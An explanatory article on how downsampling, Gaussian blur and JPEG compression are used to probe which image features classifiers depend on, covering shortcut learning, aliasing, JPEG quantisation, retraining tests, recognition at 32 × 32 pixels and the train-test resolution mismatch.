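# Lower resolution, blur and JPEG compression as tests of what image classifiers rely on

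## What downsampling, blur and JPEG compression remove, and how they are used as tests

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a grid of pixel values, and returns a label such as "cat" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their decision rule from a large set of labelled pictures instead of having it written by a programmer. ImageNet, one of the most widely used sets, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. During training, a procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its answers agree with the labels. The resulting rule can depend on anything in the pixels that correlates with the label, such as the object's outline, its surface texture, or a trace left by a camera, scanner or file format.

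An easy way to test whether a classifier relies on fine detail is to degrade the pictures in a known way and see how its predictions change. Shrinking, blurring and JPEG compression all remove detail that varies over a few pixels, such as texture, sharp edges and sensor noise, while mostly preserving the broad layout. If the classifier still works on the degraded pictures, it probably didn't rely much on fine detail. This inference is uncertain because the three operations remove different things, two of them can also add things that weren't in the original, and a fall in accuracy has at least two possible explanations.

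### Shortcuts, and the limits of heatmaps

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Researchers also use the word for the signal such a rule relies on, which correlates with the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task.

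Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and not shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same arrangement cannot distinguish between these rules. Geirhos and colleagues also list, among the shortcuts that networks have used, high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye, which blur and compression are good at exposing.

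An alternative is to use attribution methods, which score each pixel's importance to one prediction and draw the scores as a heatmap. But a heatmap has only one number per location, and an object's texture and shape occupy the same location, so the heatmap can't separate them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph that a network labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether the network had relied on the colour of these parts, their shape or both. Clues spread over many pixels, such as sensor noise or background blur, are even harder to identify from a heatmap because there is no one place to highlight.

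Heatmaps may also bias people towards naming parts of the object. In the user study from *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps more often named legs, outline, tail and belly as the features that mattered, while those who didn't see them more often named background and colour. Someone who sees a bright patch on a dog's leg will tend to name the leg, although the network may have responded to the texture of the fur.

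### Spatial frequency

Any picture is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own direction, strength and spacing. A wave's period is the distance in pixels from one light stripe to the next, and its spatial frequency f is one divided by the period, in cycles per pixel. Long-period waves carry the broad layout of a scene, and short-period waves carry the fine detail. The highest-frequency wave that a pixel grid can hold alternates from one pixel to the next, so it has a period of 2 pixels and a frequency of 0.5.

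The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. A low-pass filter is any operation that keeps the low frequencies and removes the high ones. The crudest version, as *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) defines it, takes the Fourier transform, zeroes everything outside a square of chosen width around the low frequencies, and transforms back.

Removing high frequencies from an image can blur shapes as well as textures, and it can leave coarse textures visible. A sharp outline needs high frequencies, while a brick wall close to the camera is a texture that repeats perhaps every 40 pixels. The test therefore gives fairly direct information about the scale of the evidence a classifier uses, but only indirect information about whether that evidence is texture or shape.

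### Downsampling

Downsampling by a factor k leaves one pixel in each direction where there were k. The sampling theorem sets the limit on what can survive. In the form that lecture slides from Georgia Tech and the University of Washington give it, a wave needs at least two samples per cycle. With samples k pixels apart, only waves with periods longer than 2k of the original pixels get through. Shrinking a picture from 256 pixels across to 16 means k = 16, so everything with a period under 32 pixels goes. Enlarging the result to 256 pixels again does not bring it back. (Without the enlargement every object also becomes smaller in pixels, which is a separate disturbance to a network.)

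The way software shrinks a picture determines what happens to the waves that are too fast. The naive method keeps only every k-th pixel. If k = 4 and the picture contains stripes with a period of 5 pixels, each step from one kept pixel to the next covers four fifths of a cycle. The resulting values are identical to those from stripes that go through one fifth of a cycle per step, so the small picture shows broad stripes with a period of 20 original pixels, which the original picture doesn't contain. This effect is called aliasing, and *Sampling and Convolution* (Zhu, 2025) describes it as high frequencies masquerading as low ones.

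The remedy is to blur the image before subsampling it. Stronger shrinking needs a wider blur, and not every library widens it. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank a drawing of a circle by a factor of 8 with several common packages. Pillow, the standard Python imaging library, widened its filter with the shrinking factor and produced a clean small circle. The versions of OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow they tested used a fixed-width filter by default and produced broken circles, much like those from naive subsampling. All these packages offer methods with the same names ("bilinear", "bicubic"), but methods with the same name can produce different images in different packages.

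The differences have a large effect on the features a network computes. Parmar and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which passes two sets of images through a network trained on ImageNet and compares the mean and spread of their features. Two identical sets score 0. The researchers shrank the same face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels in different ways and compared each version with Pillow's bicubic one. Pillow's bilinear version scored 0.64, the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions 4.34 and 4.36, and naive subsampling 7.43. Faces from StyleGAN2, a strong image generator of the time, scored 2.98 against real faces when both were resized with Pillow's bicubic method, so by this measure, switching from Pillow to TensorFlow or PyTorch changed the real photographs more than replacing them with artificial ones.

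If the software used for a downsampling test causes aliasing, some of the fine detail remains in the small image as coarse patterns, and a classifier that classifies the small image correctly may be using them. If different classes were resized with different libraries, the classifier can also use the differences in resizing as a shortcut.

Even a filter of the right width lets through some of the detail it is meant to remove, because an ideal low-pass filter would have to be infinitely wide. For example, the common method of averaging each 16 × 16 square into one pixel leaves a wave with a period of 21 pixels at about 30% of its strength, and what remains reappears as a wave with a period of 64 pixels. "Shrinking to 16 pixels removes all periods under 32" is a good rule of thumb, but it is exactly true only for the ideal filter.

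### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that follow a bell curve. The width of the curve, its standard deviation σ in pixels, is the only setting. The effect on frequencies is simple: the blur multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency f by

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

Setting this to one half and solving gives a period of about 5.34σ, which is about 10.7 pixels at σ = 2 and about 213 pixels at σ = 40. On a picture 256 pixels wide, a blur of σ = 40 leaves little beyond a vague gradient from one side to the other. The table compares the share of amplitude that remains at some other periods after blurring and after ideal downsampling from 256 pixels to 16.

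| Period in pixels | Blur, σ = 2 | Blur, σ = 40 | Shrinking 256 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | practically none | removed |
| 8 | 29% | practically none | removed |
| 16 | 73% | practically none | removed |
| 64 | 98% | 0.04% | kept |
| 128 | 99.5% | 15% | kept |
| 256 | 99.9% | 62% | kept |

So blurring an image with σ = 40 is much harsher than shrinking it to 16 pixels, though someone looking at a 16-pixel thumbnail might guess the opposite.

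Blur also has no sharp cut-off. The factor becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic one could divide by it and recover the original picture. Rounding finally destroys the information, because ordinary image files store brightness in 256 whole steps. A strong wave of period 4 with an amplitude of 100 brightness levels still has an amplitude of about 0.7 of a level after a blur of σ = 2. A person would not see that, but a network trained on blurred pictures might conceivably detect it, so it matters which σ the experimenter used and whether the blurred pictures were saved as ordinary files or with their fractional values.

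Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, applied Gaussian blur (σ = 2, with an 11-pixel window) to 800 ImageNet photographs. About 31% of the high-frequency energy remained, so the blur does suppress texture. But one of their two measures of preserved shape, the match between the brightness gradients of the blurred and original pictures, fell to 0.58. A bilateral filter, which averages only neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so spares strong edges, kept that measure at 0.86 but left 49% of the high-frequency energy. None of the five smoothing filters they compared removed texture without also losing some shape, as one would expect, since sharp outlines consist partly of high frequencies.

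### JPEG compression

JPEG is the usual file format for photographs, and it saves space by discarding what people are unlikely to notice. It first separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at reduced resolution, which is a downsampling in its own right. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform to every block separately. For a block with pixel values p(x, y), where x and y run from 0 to 7, the transform gives 64 coefficients

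F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ p(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16],

with C(0) = 1/√2 and C = 1 otherwise. The sum runs over all 64 pixels. Each coefficient is the strength of one wave pattern within the block. F(0, 0) is eight times the average brightness, and F(7, 7) belongs to the finest checkerboard-like pattern. Nothing is lost so far, since 64 pixels have become 64 coefficients.

JPEG loses information when it rounds each coefficient F to the nearest whole multiple of a step size Q(u, v), which is set by a table. Any coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero. The standard brightness table, reproduced in Cogranne's *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables* (2018), has a step of 16 for the average, 11 for the slowest horizontal wave and 99 for the finest pattern, so fine detail is rounded more coarsely. The JPEG quality factor q, from 1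 to 100, scales the table. According to *Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (2021), the scale s is 200 − 2q for qualities of 50 and above and 5000/q below that, and each table entry T becomes (s × T + 50)/100, rounded down. At quality 100 this formula gives steps of zero, so software uses a step of 1 instead.

Take a highest-frequency coefficient of 40 and follow it through four settings.

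| Quality factor | Step | 40 divided by step | Value after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 60 | 79 | 0.51 | 79 |
| 75 | 50 | 0.80 | 50 |
| 96 | 8 | 5.00 | 40 |

JPEG removes the detail at quality 50 and preserves it fully at quality 96. At quality 60 it nearly doubles the coefficient, which no low-pass filter would do. Blur weakens every wave of a given frequency by the same proportion, whereas JPEG removes the weak ones and keeps the strong ones, sometimes exaggerating them. Faint patterns such as sensor noise therefore tend to disappear under compression well before strong edges do.

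JPEG also creates structure. It rounds each block independently, so neighbouring blocks no longer quite match at their edges, and a regular grid of boundaries appears. *An algorithm for improving the quality of compacted JPEG image* (2012) attributes this grid to the combination of coarse rounding and independent blocks. Even a smooth sky can produce it. Suppose the brightness rises from left to right by a quarter of a level per pixel, or two levels per block. At quality 50, the coefficient for the slowest horizontal wave is about 4.6, less than half its step of 11, so it rounds to zero and the block becomes flat. The next block also becomes flat, but two levels brighter, because the average moves in steps of 16/8 = 2 levels. The smooth gradient is replaced by flat bands with an edge every 8 pixels.

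Software also adds its own marks. According to *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024), libjpeg, the open-source reference program, introduced a high-frequency horizontal pattern when reducing colour resolution until version 7, because of how it rounded to whole numbers. libjpeg's integer versions of the cosine transform leave further rounding errors that differ between the horizontal and vertical directions.

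A network can respond strongly to these changes even when a person doesn't notice them. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel face photographs at Pillow's default quality of 75, the FID between the compressed and uncompressed versions was 21, although the two were hard to tell apart by eye. Even quality 100 loses information, because JPEG still rounds the coefficients to whole numbers and reduces the colour resolution. The same quality factor can also mean different things in different software, since, as Cogranne points out, many digital cameras and editing programs such as Photoshop use their own quantisation tables. Forensic investigators use those tables to work out where a picture came from, but a classifier can also learn a wrong rule from the differences between them.

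### The fixed-model test

In a fixed-model test, the experimenter degrades only the test images and scores an already trained classifier on them. This has the considerable advantages of taking little compute and evaluating the model in question itself.

These tests give their clearest result when accuracy holds up, which shows that the model does not need whatever the operation removed. The model may still use that information when it is present. For example, it may use texture and outline together on clean images, but outline alone when the texture is missing.

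A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The operation may have removed evidence that the model needs, or it may have produced images unlike anything in the training set, on which the model behaves erratically even though the evidence is still there. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) credits this objection to Dabkowski and Gal (2017) and Fong and Vedaldi (2017).

Burgert and colleagues re-examined a well-known claim that convolutional networks, long the dominant type of image classifier, rely on texture where people rely on shape. They degraded pictures from 16 everyday categories in several ways. Under the bilateral filter, which smooths texture while keeping edges, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) kept 80% of its original accuracy, and people kept 98%. When the researchers cut the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which leaves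 texture in place and destroys outlines, the network kept 28% and people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture.

The 80% is good evidence that this network does not need the texture the filter removed, although the filter left about half of the high-frequency energy in place. The 28% is a less reliable measure of reliance on shape, because shuffling also fills the picture with straight false edges, and the network had not been trained on such pictures. The same architecture with a more modern training recipe kept 62%. The newer recipe may have trained it to use a wider range of evidence, or the recipe's heavy artificial distortion of the training pictures may have prepared it for broken-up images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that suppression introduces artefacts and that some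 suppressions resemble some of the training distortions.

### The retraining test

In a retraining test, the experimenter degrades both the training and the test images and trains a new model from scratch at each level of degradation, so the degradation is already familiar to the model when it is tested.

The standard argument for doing so comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), grades heatmap methods. In every training and test picture, it replaces the pixels that a method ranks as most important with the average colour, then trains new networks on the altered pictures and measures how far accuracy falls. A good heatmap should identify the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most.

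The most striking figures come from the control condition, in which the pixels to be replaced were a random choice. With 90% of the pixels gone, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet pictures dropped from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%. Anyone running only a fixed-model test would have concluded that the remaining tenth of the pixels was nearly worthless. New networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Of the 76 points lost in the fixed-model test, then, at most about 13 reflect missing information, and the other 63 reflect a network confronted with pictures it had no practice with. (The heatmaps did badly too. Three widely used methods did no better than the random choice at finding the pixels that mattered.)

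The objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) compares ROAR with a method that keeps the model fixed, and argues that the fixed-model score concerns that particular model, while ROAR is more an indication of which features in the dataset are informative. Hooker and colleagues concede that the two models differ, but reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well.

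That reply covers only one direction, and Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data shows the weakness of the other. Each example had 16 features. Four carried a weak signal about the label, and all 16 carried a strong shared noise. When they removed the 12 features without signal, the accuracy of the already trained linear model fell quickly, while a retrained model lost no accuracy. They take this as a success for ROAR, since the 12 features were uninformative. But a linear model can use such features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model probably did this. The retrained model found another way to cancel the noise, which shows that a model can manage without the 12 features but doesn't show whether the original model used them.

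The same holds for blur. If a network trained and tested on heavily blurred pictures does nearly as well as one trained on sharp pictures, the coarse content is enough for the task on that dataset. The network trained on sharp pictures may still have used fine texture, because texture was available and easier to learn. The coarse content is also not necessarily legitimate evidence, since background colour and differences in overall brightness between two scanners survive even heavy blur.

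A retrained model's failure also calls for some caution, because a trained network gives only a lower bound on the information in the pictures. Another architecture or a longer training run might have found more. It helps to degrade the pictures in several steps, which Hooker and colleagues recommend because features can be redundant. When two features carry the same information, accuracy drops only once both are removed.

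A variant trains a separate classifier on each range of frequencies. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with real photographs and the output of an image generator. Their classifiers did poorly with only the very lowest frequencies and well on every other range. As a control, they trained classifiers to separate two batches from the same generator, and accuracy stayed between 50% and 51%, close to chance. This shows that the procedure does not produce false differences, but it cannot rule out a trace that all the real photographs share and the generated images lack, such as one left by compression of the original files.

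### The cue-editing test

The experimenter has to test for a trace of that sort specifically. A cue-editing test adds one suspected trace to the test images, or removes it, and checks whether the predictions move towards the class that the trace went with in training. The star-and-moon experiment used the same logic, changing the location of the shapes, which was the suspected cue, but not the shapes themselves.

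The test is more informative when it shows which wrong labels the network gives, as well as how far accuracy falls. Suppose the cat pictures in a training set were JPEG files and the dog pictures were not. Compressing new dog pictures might lower accuracy simply because compression damages them. But if the network labels the compressed dogs as cats, and still labels compressed cats as cats, general damage is a poor explanation. Because the network might label any degraded picture as a cat, it helps to also try an edit that does similar damage without leaving JPEG traces, such as a mild blur. Another useful check is to compress the same pictures for a second network, trained on data in which compression was not correlated with the label.

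A positive result shows that the tested model responds to this trace and that the trace affects its answers. Measuring how much of the model's ordinary accuracy depends on the trace requires test images in which the trace no longer goes with the label. A negative result rules out only this trace, and the network may be using another that nobody has thought of. Broad operations have an advantage here, since blur removes fine-grained clues without anyone having to identify them.

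In a planted-cue experiment, researchers make a trace correlate with the label during training so that a network can learn it, then use edited test images to confirm that it did. Since they then know the network relies on the trace, they can check whether a heatmap or another explanation method finds it.

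## Recognising scenes and objects in 32 × 32 pixel images

People can recognise scenes and objects quite well at 32 × 32 pixels, and so can networks, though accuracy varies a lot between categories. If people couldn't recognise images this coarse, a downsampling test in which a classifier failed at that size would reveal little about the classifier.

### What people recognise in thumbnails

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2008) asked six people to sort 585 colour photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, forest, coast and highway. Each photograph appeared at a resolution of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 256 pixels on a side. The researchers enlarged the small versions with smooth interpolation, because visible square pixels make recognition harder. Six other people did the same task in greyscale.

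At 32 × 32 pixels in colour, participants chose the right scene more than 80% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Their performance was only 7% lower than at 256 × 256, which has 64 times as many pixels. Even at full resolution, participants could not be expected to score 100%, because the categories overlap and the same photograph could reasonably be "street" or "inside city". In greyscale, people needed about 64 × 64 pixels to do similarly well. Below these sizes, performance fell quickly.

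So colour makes up for some of the lost resolution. A 32 × 32 colour picture also contains a similar amount of data to a 64 × 64 greyscale one (3,072 numbers compared with 4,096). Shrinking and blurring leave broad areas of colour intact, so a classifier that still works on tiny pictures may be responding to a blue upper half and a green lower half rather than to outlines. Repeating the test in greyscale would help show whether it relies on colour.

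To test object recognition, Torralba and colleagues used photographs from the 2006 PASCAL challenge, a contest for object recognition programs. Four people each looked at 200 to 400 pictures, shrunk to 32 pixels on the shorter side, and judged whether each contained a car. They missed around 10% of the cars but clearly outperformed the best programs in the contest, which used the full-resolution pictures. Those programs predate modern neural networks, so the comparison mainly shows how much evidence the small pictures still contain.

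People can also name individual objects at this size. Torralba (2009), in *How many pixels make an image?*, found that observers of 32 × 32 colour scenes could report four to five of the objects in them with 80% accuracy, even though some of those objects were unrecognisable when cut out and shown alone. In the earlier experiments, too, people could name objects only a few pixels across inside a scene but not in isolation. Torralba and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to context, such as a bed suggesting that the pale blob next to it is probably a lamp. A classifier that labels a tiny picture correctly may likewise be using very little information from the object itself.

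These results led Torralba and colleagues to choose 32 × 32 for the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. They call it the "minimum viable size" for recognition, but accept that some visual tasks need more. For faces, they cite earlier work in which 16 × 16 was enough. The small format also made the collection practical. They searched the web for 75,062 English nouns and stored 79,302,017 images in 760 gigabytes, which fitted on one hard disk. The creators withdrew the dataset in 2020 because its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs.

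They also tested machine recognition with a very simple method that compares a new picture with the stored ones pixel by pixel and takes its label from the closest matches. It recognised people, a particularly common class in the collection, about as well as detectors built for that class. Given enough examples, a program could therefore recognise at least some classes from coarse content alone.

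### Minimal recognisable images

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until more than half of viewers could not name the object. They called the last version that most people still recognised a minimal recognisable image. Cropping this image slightly more or lowering its resolution slightly further reduced the share of people who answered correctly by 71 percentage points on average. When the researchers gave computer vision models the same pairs of images, the drop was only 14 points and varied widely (±24). They concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked.

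Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, objected that the images had come from a search for the limits of human recognition. They ran a similar search with BagNet-33, a network that bases its decisions on patches of 33 × 33 pixels. At each step, their program tried several smaller or coarser versions of the picture and kept the one the network classified best. It stopped when every further reduction pushed the probability of the correct class below 0.5. On the original photographs from the human study, the average drop in this probability was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, it fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

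This objection seems right. The search guarantees a drop for whoever takes part in it, because it stops where their success rate goes from above one half to below. Another viewer may find both versions easy or both impossible, and so show hardly any drop. An earlier experiment that Funke and colleagues discuss found the reverse of the human study. When a machine search chose the fragile images, a network had a moderately large drop and people had a small one.

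The figures 0.99 and 0.71 measure different things, so they do not show that the network is more fragile than people. The human figure is a share of people, who differ from one another. The network's figure is a change in the probability given by a single network, and such probabilities are often close to 0 or 1.

Redundancy probably explains why cutting the number of pixels by a factor of 64 made little difference in the scene experiments, while a slight reduction makes a minimal image unrecognisable. A whole scene contains many clues to the same answer, so losing some of them does little harm. The search for a minimal image has already removed the spare clues, so every remaining one is needed. Average accuracy can therefore fall smoothly with resolution even when individual pictures become unrecognisable abruptly, each at a different point.

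### Networks trained on small pictures

In *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) set out to make a benchmark that needed less computation, but their experiment also works as a retraining test. They shrank every picture in ImageNet to 64, 32 or 16 pixels on a side, kept all 1,000 classes, and trained new networks at each size. In the table, top-1 error is the share of test pictures for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its five best guesses is right.

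| Picture size | Weights in the network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 8.9 million | 59.94% | 35.10% |
| 32 × 32 | 9.5 million | 45.36% | 21.36% |
| 32 × 32 | 37.1 million | 40.96% | 18.87% |
| 64 × 64 | 37.6 million | 32.34% | 12.64% |

With networks of about the same size, going from 16 to 32 pixels lowered the top-1 error by about 15 points, and going from 32 to 64 lowered it by about 9. Random guessing would give an error of 99.9%, so even the 16-pixel images contain a lot of usable information.

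Chrabaszcz and colleagues point out that their best 32-pixel result matches that of AlexNet, the pioneering network of 2012, which had errors of 40.7% and 18.2% on pictures with about 50 times as many pixels. This is striking, but it reflects five years of progress in network design as well as the value of coarse content. A fairer yardstick is the ResNet-50 that Hooker and colleagues trained on full-size pictures, whose accuracy of 76.68% corresponds to a top-1 error of about 23%. On that comparison, shrinking to 64 pixels costs roughly 9 points and shrinking to 32 costs roughly 18. (The architectures differ, so these are only approximate.)

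Network size affected accuracy more than image size did. On the same 32 × 32 pixel images, the smallest network, with 0.13 million weights, had a top-1 error of 79.83%, almost twice that of the largest. Anyone who had trained only the smallest network would have greatly underestimated how much information the images contain.

Fine detail leaking into the small pictures through imperfect filtering is unlikely to explain much of the accuracy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared six ways of shrinking images, using a small network. Five gave very similar results, including simple averaging and Lanczos, a filter that comes closer to the ideal cut-off. The sixth, naive subsampling, did worst at every training setting they tried. It also produces the most aliasing, so the resulting false patterns seem to have hurt accuracy more than they helped.

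So coarse content is enough for a correct first choice on about 59% of ImageNet's test pictures at 32 pixels, and perhaps more with a better network. This does not show whether a network trained on sharp pictures uses that content. In an example from a different task, Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether a line drawing contained a closed outline, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. BagNet-33, which has access only to small patches, reached nearly 90%, so local evidence was evidently enough for most drawings. The telltale feature was a short line with a loose end, which occurred only in drawings with an open outline.

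Funke and colleagues checked whether the ResNet-50 used the same clue by testing both networks on drawings in which the distracting lines were often short as well, so that loose ends no longer revealed the answer. BagNet-33 failed and the ResNet-50 still did well, so the ResNet-50 could not have depended heavily on this clue. A network trained on 32-pixel photographs is a stand-in of the same kind as BagNet-33, so its solution may also differ from that of a network trained on sharp photographs.

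### Pretrained models tested on small pictures

*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about existing models, because it tested 66 pretrained models on 15 datasets without retraining them. All of these models learned from pictures paired with text, most of them from hundreds of millions of pairs or more. One part of such a model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". To classify a picture, the model compares the picture's list with the list for each candidate label and picks the best match, so it can handle new labels without further training.

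The researchers shrank each test picture, then enlarged it to the size the model expects. The table gives results for one model, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, which has about 150 million weights. The values in the middle column come from applying the sampling theorem to a picture 224 pixels wide.

| Shrunk to | Periods removed | Mean accuracy on 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 224 (original) | none | 69.6% |
| 128 | under 3.5 pixels | 68.8% |
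| 64 | under 7 pixels | 65.2% |
| 32 | under 14 pixels | 53.5% |
| 16 | under 28 pixels | 28.1% |

Removing nearly everything that varies over fewer than 7 pixels lowered the model's accuracy by only 4.4 points, so it doesn't need fine detail for most of the pictures it classifies correctly.

Another experiment suggests that the model still uses fine detail when it is present. Pathak and colleagues passed the small pictures through super-resolution programs, which fill in plausible-looking detail, before giving them to the model. With slightly different image preparation, its accuracy on 64-pixel pictures was 63.8% without such a program and between 49.4% and 55.6% with the four programs they tried at that size. If the model ignored the invented detail, its accuracy should have stayed about the same. But super-resolution can also distort larger shapes, so the loss may not be entirely due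 to fine detail.

The steep fall at 16 pixels could be due to missing information, unfamiliar pictures, or both. Pathak and colleagues partly separated these explanations by freezing the model and adding a small number of new weights, trained to make its output for a small picture resemble its output for the sharp version. The training pictures came from an image generator, not from any of the 15 datasets. Accuracy at 16 pixels rose from 28.1% to 31.3%, and for MetaCLIP, a similar model, from 23.4% to 30.2%. The test pictures contained no more information than before, so at least this part of the original loss was due to how the models handled them.

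Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy. The next table shows the average share of full-resolution accuracy kept by each of four versions of CLIP, an influential model of this type from OpenAI. The first two are convolutional networks, and the others are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and relate them to one another.

| CLIP version | Weights | Kept at 64 pixels | Kept at 32 | Kept at 16 |
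|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 102 million | 70% | 33% | 10% |
| ResNet-50x64 | 623 million | 79% | 44% | 12% |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 83% | 53% | 21% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 87% | 63% | 26% |

Within each type, the larger model kept more of its accuracy, but type mattered more than size. The smaller transformer did better than a convolutional network with four times as many weights. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned pictures, also generally held up better than models trained on the much larger LAION-2B. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to the quality of DataComp-1B.

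The share of accuracy kept is a slightly treacherous measure, because a model that was guessing to begin with has nothing to lose. One version of ALBEF, another model in the benchmark, recognised 2.7% of aircraft types at full resolution and 1.0% at 16 pixels, which is exactly chance for 100 types. It nevertheless "kept" 37% of its accuracy. To correct for this, Pathak and colleagues multiply the share kept by

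1 − exp(−200E²),

where E is the model's full-resolution accuracy minus chance. For ALBEF on aircraft, E is 0.017, the factor is about 0.056, and the score drops from 37% to 2%. For a model well above chance the factor is close to 1.

They then average the corrected scores with weights chosen to give unusual datasets, such as satellite images, more influence on the ranking of models. By this measure, the larger CLIP transformer is still ahead at 32 pixels, with 51% against 45%, but slightly behind at 16, with 18% against 20%. The advantage of size therefore looks fairly solid at 32 pixels, but at 16 it depends on which measure is used.

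### Breeds, bird species and other similar classes

The evidence is mixed on whether coarse content fails first on fine-grained classes, meaning classes that resemble one another, such as breeds of dog or species of bird. On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, Pathak and colleagues found that EVA-02-CLIP-B/16 correctly classified 82.5% of pictures at 32 pixels and 51.8% at 16, where guessing would give under 3%. At 32 pixels, the right breed was among its top five predictions 98.5% of the time. These figures are well above the model's averages over all 15 datasets.

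The word "fine-grained" is a little misleading here, because it describes how similar the categories are, not the size of the features that separate them. Many breeds differ in coat colour or build, which cover a large part of the picture. Plastic bags are everyday objects that people would not confuse with trolleybuses, but they were the hardest class for one of the 32-pixel networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained. The network's five best guesses included the right label for 26% of plastic bags and for every trolleybus.

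The same experiment gives a figure for one bird, the bulbul, a songbird. It ranked 500th out of 1,000 classes, with the right label among the network's five best guesses 80% of the time. A network can score well on this measure by listing five similar birds, so the figure is weak evidence that it can tell species apart. Pathak and colleagues also show a model that was right at full resolution but confused a vulture with a bald eagle in a shrunken picture. They chose their examples to illustrate that such mistakes are often sensible, so this one does not indicate how common the mistakes are.

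A bird 20 centimetres long that takes up half the width of a photograph is 112 pixels long when the image is 224 pixels wide, and 16 pixels long when it is 32 pixels wide. A pale ring 5 millimetres across around the bird's eye shrinks from nearly 3 pixels wide to less than half a pixel, so it can do little more than slightly lighten one or two pixels. A red breast 5 centimetres across would still be 4 pixels wide. Two species that differ in breast colour should therefore remain easy to separate at 32 pixels, while two that differ only in the eye ring probably would not. Average accuracy over a whole dataset of birds would depend heavily on how many pairs of each kind the dataset included.

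## Training at one resolution and testing at another

Chrabaszcz and colleagues gave their networks small pictures directly, whereas Pathak and colleagues enlarged the small pictures first. A dog in a shrunken picture has lost fine detail and covers fewer pixels. Enlarging the picture restores the dog's size but not the lost detail. The difference matters because convolutional networks have no built-in ability to recognise an object at different sizes and have to learn this from their training pictures.

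Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) found in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that the standard way of preparing ImageNet pictures makes objects look larger in training than in testing. An ordinary ResNet-50 became more accurate when they tested it on larger pictures than it had trained on. Their correction for the mismatch is called FixRes.

### Apparent object size

To add variety, the usual training routine crops a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture's area and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. In testing, the routine shrinks the whole picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels and crops the central 224 × 224, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Both crops end up the same size, but objects usually look larger in the training crop.

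To see how much more, take a square picture of side L containing an object of width w, and let the random crop be a square whose side is a fraction σ of L. The widths that reach the network are

training: w × 224 / (σL)

testing: w × 256 / L

and dividing the test width by the training width gives σ × 256/224, or about 1.14σ. The routine draws the area σ² evenly between 0.08 and 1, so σ itself runs from 0.28 to 1, with an average of

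(2/3) × (1 − 0.28³) / (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71.

The average ratio is therefore about 0.81 (Touvron and colleagues give 0.80). Objects look roughly a fifth smaller in testing than in training.

Suppose the picture is 500 pixels across and contains a dog 200 pixels wide. In testing, the dog is 102 pixels wide. In training, a crop with half the picture's area has a side of 354 pixels, and resizing it to 224 makes the dog 127 pixels wide. At the extremes, a crop of the whole picture makes the dog 90 pixels wide, and a crop of only 8% of the area would make it 317 pixels wide, too wide for the frame.

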